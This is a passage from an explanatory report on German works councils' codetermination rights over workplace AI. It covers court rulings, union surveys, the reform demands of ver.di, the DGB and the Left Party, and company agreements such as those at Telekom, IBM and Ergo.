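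A second decision also narrows the council's strongest right. Councils often use negotiations under no. 6 to demand rules on how long the employer may keep personal data and where it stores them. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the regional labour court of Hesse held on 5 December 2024 (case 5 TaBV 4/24) that data protection law is not subject to compulsory codetermination under no. 6. The insurer could use this ruling against a council that wants individual handling times deleted after a week. The council could answer that the deadline limits the monitoring itself, which no. 6 covers. The outcome of such disputes will probably depend on how a council words its demand.

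### What works councils report

The largest recent survey of works councils on AI comes from IG Metall, so it covers industry rather than ver.di's services. *einblick* reports that councils in 2,600 companies took part, and 27% of them said their establishment used AI. The figure was 75% in companies with 3,000 or more employees, so a works council evidently does not keep AI out of a large company. Of the councils with experience of AI, 73% saw it make work easier, but 32% saw more surveillance and outside control of the work. Job losses were seen by 20%, and new jobs by 4%. AI helped to select applicants in 18% of cases, which again fits the DGB's point about screening.

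ver.di's own survey of 2025 asked employees in information and communication technology instead of their councils. More than 13,000 answered. Only 5% said that they had substantial influence on how their employer introduced AI at their workplace, and 53% said that it increased the monitoring of their work. This is a sector where no. 6 should apply to a great deal of software. It is possible that councils negotiated good rules of which employees know little. Among about 10,000 employees whom the chemical workers' union IGBCE surveyed, a third said that their company had a works agreement on AI, and production workers heard about such agreements less often than IT staff.

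*einblick* also cites a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, which researches the digital society, in which half of the establishments did not practise codetermination cooperatively. These figures support ver.di's view that employees have too little influence over AI. They cannot show that the 2021 provisions are to blame, because a works council may be weak for other reasons, such as lack of time or knowledge.

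### The missing evaluation

The government's evaluation should provide more information. The Institute for Applied Economic Research (IAW) in Tübingen and the Institute for Work and Qualification are carrying it out. The IAW's *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)* describes a study of how the Act has been put into practice and what effects it has had. In May 2026, a month before the five years were up, the IAW still listed the study as ongoing. The results do not seem to have been published since.

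In the Bundesrat resolution *Drucksache 239/25 (Beschluss)* (2025), the federal states credited the Act with a first contribution to reform but found that the Works Constitution Act is no longer adequate for a digital working world. The textile employers' association Südwesttextil disagrees, warning in *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2026) that wider rights over digital technology would bring more bureaucracy and legal uncertainty.

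An evaluation of the Act will not cover the many ver.di members in public offices, who have staff councils instead of works councils. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal law on staff councils contains no rules on AI. Some observers have called for parliament to add them, though Zöllner asks whether the lack of such rules really leaves staff councils with weaker rights.

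The most useful figure the evaluation could give works councils is the number of them that call in an expert under the new rule each year.

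## What stronger rights does ver.di demand, and what has it won?

ver.di's own list of demands is short. Apart from procedural codetermination, Müller asked in 2023 only for further codetermination rights, without naming them. The details come from the DGB's joint positions.

### From planning to evaluation

Employers usually buy AI software ready-made. By the time a works council sees it, the vendor has decided what the system measures, and the employer has often decided what to use it for. The DGB's concept paper *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit* (2020) starts from the premise that shaping an AI system has to begin while it is still being conceived and developed.

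The legal tool for this is the process agreement, a works agreement on how a project runs. It sets out what the employer must disclose, when the employer and works council must agree, and when they review the results. They can already sign one voluntarily. The DGB's *Mitbestimmung bewahren und weiterentwickeln*, a motion its congress adopted in May 2026, demands a binding right to enforce such agreements, especially for new technology such as AI. If the employer refused, the council could go to the conciliation board.

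Another motion from the same congress, the DGB's *Schutz- und Gestaltungsrechte von Beschäftigten und Gewerkschaften verteidigen und ausbauen*, covers the stages themselves. It demands codetermination over planning and introduction, and in particular over the risk class of an AI system, the assessment of its effects in the establishment, and its later evaluation. For the insurer with its claims software, this could run as follows:

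1. Before choosing a vendor, the insurer and the works council agree on the purpose of the system and on the documents the vendor must supply.
2. They put each function in a risk class, perhaps with a traffic-light scheme. Sorting claims might be yellow and ranking applicants for promotion red.
3. A few clerks try the system, and both sides assess what it does to their workload.
4. They agree on the terms for the whole department.
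5. After a year, or after a major update, they evaluate the system and can change the terms.

Today the insurer could settle most of these points alone after consulting the council.

The risk class determines how closely anyone examines the system afterwards. Müller's slides include the scale that the government's Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019. At the lowest level, a person decides with the help of a computed result; at the middle level, the result leaves that person little room to decide otherwise; and at the highest, the system decides alone. An insurer that may classify its own system can put the promotion ranking at the lowest level, even if managers always follow it.

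KIDD, a labour ministry project, has tried involving employees this early. By arrangement with the employees' representatives, a panel of up to 15 people with different perspectives examines an AI system, and IT specialists translate the panel's concerns into technical requirements. According to Müller, such a panel finds about 80% of all problems, though this figure calls for some caution because nobody knows how many problems an AI system has in total.

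### Systems that keep changing

The main argument for a procedural right remains the DGB's point that AI systems can change after their introduction. Suppose the insurer and its council agree on everything in January. By autumn the vendor has retrained the model, which now sends most serious injury claims to the same six clerks. The insurer has not planned a new working procedure, so it is unclear whether it has to consult the council again. Müller proposes "living agreements" that the two sides regularly adapt to the system.

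This argument is weaker for monitoring than for other subjects. Section 87(1) no. 6 covers the use of a technical device as well as its introduction, so the insurer would need the council's agreement again if an update recorded more about the clerks. A council can also insist on an update clause when it first negotiates. A procedural right would change the most for the distribution of work, where the council has no such power.

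Employers' associations such as the BDA see the same continual updates as a reason against wider rights. Detlef Gerst of IG Metall lists the objections people raise to involving employees at all: it costs more, takes longer and weakens the aims, and employees lack the expertise.

Gerst does not share these objections, but concedes that works councils seldom have enough time or information, and that the shortages are worse in smaller establishments. This supports the employers' case, because a right to codetermine five stages instead of one gives more work to councils that already have too little time, and projects may have to wait for the council. The DGB congress wanted employers to release one council member from all normal work in establishments with 100 employees, instead of 200 as now. It also asked for easier access to experts, and for an hour a week in which all employees could take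 part in such decisions. Employers would bear most of the cost, so these proposals are unlikely to persuade them.

A process agreement could also save time if the two sides negotiate one framework and then apply it to many systems. It is hard to predict whether this would happen under a statutory right, because the companies that have tried such agreements did so voluntarily.

### Personal data

Employers process much personal data that no. 6 does not cover, such as an employee's qualifications, family status or bank details. If an insurer gave old personnel files to a vendor to train a model, the council would have to base any objection on another right. The Hesse ruling on data protection has made this harder.

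ver.di's early demand on personality rights pointed in this direction, and the broadest version is now in a parliamentary motion from the Left Party. Ince, Wissler and colleagues (2026), in *Zwingende Mitbestimmungsrechte des Betriebsrats ausbauen*, want compulsory codetermination over employee data protection along the whole chain of processing. The chain would run from collection through storage and analysis to transfer and deletion. The council could then demand a rule on the personnel files without first proving that anyone could use them to monitor staff.

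The DGB also wants a separate employee data protection act. Its congress recalled that the previous government had considered two measures the DGB supports: a ban on using findings from unlawful data processing, and a codetermination right over appointing and removing the data protection officer. Neither became law. European data protection law already limits what employers may do with employee data, but it leaves many choices open, such as which of two lawful storage periods to use. At present, the employer usually makes those choices.

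### The right to make the first move

For most matters in section 87(1), the works council can propose a rule itself and take it to the conciliation board. The Federal Labour Court denied this right for no. 6 in November 1989, because that provision exists to protect employees from monitoring.

The regional labour court in Hamm disagreed in July 2021, in a dispute over electronic time recording. The Federal Labour Court overturned that decision on 13 September 2022, holding that employers already have a statutory duty to record working time, so the council could not force a decision on whether to record it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether its 1989 view was still right. Lower courts may depart from that view again, but a council that relies on this takes a considerable risk.

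The DGB's congress demanded that works councils have a right of initiative in every matter subject to codetermination, which would settle the question. Such a right could be useful for AI. In a company like the one in the Hamburg ChatGPT case, staff might prefer a chatbot that the employer provides and pays for, with clear rules on its logs, to private accounts at their own expense, but the works council can currently only suggest this.

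Employers can object that a council would then decide what software they buy. The demand is also somewhat contradictory, because the unions defend no. 6 as protection against surveillance but would also use it to introduce devices that can record what people do. The conciliation board would have to weigh both interests, and it could refuse.

### Staffing, training and recruitment

When an AI system settles the easy claims, deciding how many clerks the insurer employs is part of staff planning. In its July 2025 resolution, the Bundesrat found the works council's right to be consulted on such questions out of date. Ince and colleagues want compulsory codetermination over staffing levels and work organisation.

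The Left's example comes from the household appliance maker BSH and does not involve AI. The works councils in Bretten and Nauen drew up plans for a cheaper production line and better use of capacity to save their sites. Ince and colleagues complain that management could ignore the plans. With the right they propose, the councils could have taken the plans to the conciliation board.

The BDA's point about an employer's freedom to run its business is strongest here. If the insurer wants 60 clerks and the council wants 75, a neutral outside chair could end up deciding the number, while the insurer pays the wages. The unions can answer that the board must also consider the interests of the establishment, but that may not reassure an employer. Any such right would need a careful limit on what the board can impose.

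The 2021 Act slightly strengthened the works council's rights on training. If the council and the employer cannot agree on training measures, either can call in the conciliation board. But as the DGB objected at the time, the board can only mediate, not decide. Ince and colleagues would make all vocational training subject to compulsory codetermination. The insurer's clerks could then get a course on the new system even if the insurer thought they could learn it from coworkers.

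The DGB wants a codetermination right over AI in recruitment, which would let the council negotiate over which data a screening tool may use, or whether the employer should use it at all, before any applicant is rejected. The demand is partly about future use. At a Berlin staff council conference in June 2026, Müller presented an April 2024 survey of larger service companies in industries where AI is common. According to the slides, in the HPR's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), 51% of the companies had at least one AI application, but personnel departments still had rather few.

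### What became of the demands in law

None of these demands has become law. In April 2022 the DGB and its member unions published a complete draft of a new Works Constitution Act, titled *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung für das 21. Jahrhundert*. Unions cannot introduce bills in the Bundestag, so the draft needed the government, the Bundesrat or members of parliament to take it up. The DGB congress of 2026 confirmed that the draft remains the basis of the unions' demands and contains all the changes they consider necessary.

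The Bundesrat came closest to adopting the unions' view. It called for a fundamental overhaul of the Act and, in its reasons, described the DGB's proposals as forward-looking, but its specific requests were more cautious. It asked the government to put works councils' rights over employee data on a reliable footing, especially where AI is involved. On staffing and training, it only asked the government to examine what could be improved. The resolution does not bind the government.

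| Demand | Bundesrat, July 2025 | Ince and colleagues, May 2026 | DGB congress, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI projects | Only as part of data rights | Codetermination over introduction and use | Codetermination from planning to evaluation |
| Personal data | More reliable rights | Codetermination over all processing | Better codetermination and a separate act |
| Right of initiative | For performance targets and developing skilled staff | Part of the wider codetermination rights | In every codetermination matter |
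| Staffing levels | Government to examine | Codetermination | More binding rights |
| Training | Government to examine | Codetermination over all of it | Named as an aim for AI |
| AI in recruitment | Not mentioned separately | Covered by the right over AI | Better protection against discrimination by algorithms |

The motion by Ince and colleagues goes furthest on most points, but it does not mention procedural codetermination, the one right that ver.di itself names. It asks the government for a bill rather than containing one. Because the Left is in opposition, the motion has little prospect of a majority.

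The governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to develop codetermination further. The Bundesrat's summary of the agreement lists AI, training, the handling of data at work, online elections and meetings for works councils, and digital access for unions to workplaces, but does not mention a new codetermination right over AI. In May 2026, the DGB was still waiting for the government to act and urged it to move quickly. The reform package of July 2026 emphasised introducing software and AI faster. This responds to the employers' complaint but does not rule out stronger rights elsewhere.

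### What agreements have achieved

ver.di has had more success with individual companies and industries. A working group of the union held workshops on digital work from 2017 to 2020 and in June 2021 published recommendations for agreements on digitalisation and AI. Its outline for a process agreement includes training, working time, health protection, job security and a socially acceptable way out for employees who leave. Several of these are subjects on which a works council cannot force the employer's hand.

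**Deutsche Telekom** has had an AI manifesto since 2022. Müller describes it as a standard framework for all AI systems, with especially close supervision of critical ones. Its assessments cover twelve factors, including transparency, controllability, ergonomics and usefulness for the work, whereas ordinary codetermination over IT mainly concerns the monitoring of employees. An expert group with equal numbers from the employer and employee sides develops and tests the model for rating risks and recommends ways to limit the risks. This is close to procedural codetermination, except that the group makes recommendations, whereas the conciliation board makes rulings.

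**IBM** in Germany has a group works agreement on AI, which covers several companies in the group. ver.di presented it as an example for other works councils at an online event in June 2023, and Müller still did so in 2026. The union had also worked with IBM on research into how the company's Watson AI affected skills and job satisfaction. Strictly speaking, though, a group works agreement is the achievement of the group works council that signed it. ver.di can advise the council, and many council members probably belong to the union, but ver.di is not a party to the agreement.

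ver.di's own contract at the insurer **Ergo** is a collective agreement on a "social framework" for change. The works council added an agreement on how to proceed with AI. Ergo uses two bots in long-term care insurance, one of which reads medical assessments and had to learn which letters to send and when to make back payments. Cases it cannot resolve go to the staff. Nicole Schmieden, a clerk there, told ver.di that this took pressure off the team and made the work more interesting. Schmieden's department had not shrunk, and management had announced that it would not cut jobs. This is one employee's account in a union publication, and a management announcement is weaker than a clause in a contract.

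On 10 February 2025, ver.di and the actors' union BFFS announced a collective agreement on generative AI in film and television with the producers' association Produktionsallianz. Producers need an actor's consent before they work with a digital replica, and the agreement also covers payment and transparency. The unions called it probably the first collective agreement on AI in Germany, but admitted that it did not solve every problem. A works council could hardly have obtained it, since councils normally may not negotiate pay and film crews break up when shooting ends. However, much of the protection comes from each actor's individual right to refuse rather than from codetermination.

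In the public sector, the staff council of the city of Stuttgart obtained a framework agreement on digitalisation and IT. According to DGB Baden-Württemberg, the administration must assess each AI application before use, including whether codetermination can still steer the system and how the system affects the intensity of work. Employees and staff councils also have a right to training.

All these agreements depend on an employer that is willing to sign, or a union strong enough to make it sign. Telekom and IBM sell digital technology, so they have a strong reason to show that their staff accept it. A workplace without a works council cannot have a works agreement, and ver.di can do little in a company where it has few members. The voluntary parts of a works agreement are also less secure, because they normally end with the notice period if the employer cancels the agreement. A promise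 to consult an expert group may therefore end when management no longer finds it useful.

An agreement with one employer also cannot oblige a software vendor to explain its model. Ernesto Klengel, who directs the labour law institute of the Hans Böckler Foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils are doing their best to limit the risks of AI. But he considers standards above company level indispensable in the medium term.

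### Two papers at the end of 2026

On 10 November 2026, ver.di and the Fraunhofer IAO, an institute for applied research on work, published the joint position paper *Gute Arbeit mit KI*. *Gute Arbeit mit KI* presents ten guiding theses for combining AI's potential for innovation with the interests of employees. Its subtitle refers to both involving employees and strengthening innovation, so ver.di is again presenting participation as also benefiting companies. The institute gives the theses some scientific weight, but it does not speak for employers, and the paper creates no rights for works councils.

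The DGB sought an agreement with the employers, but the common position it had reached with the BDA by December 2026 does not cover codetermination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*. The government will therefore have to start its talks on the July package without a joint proposal on codetermination.
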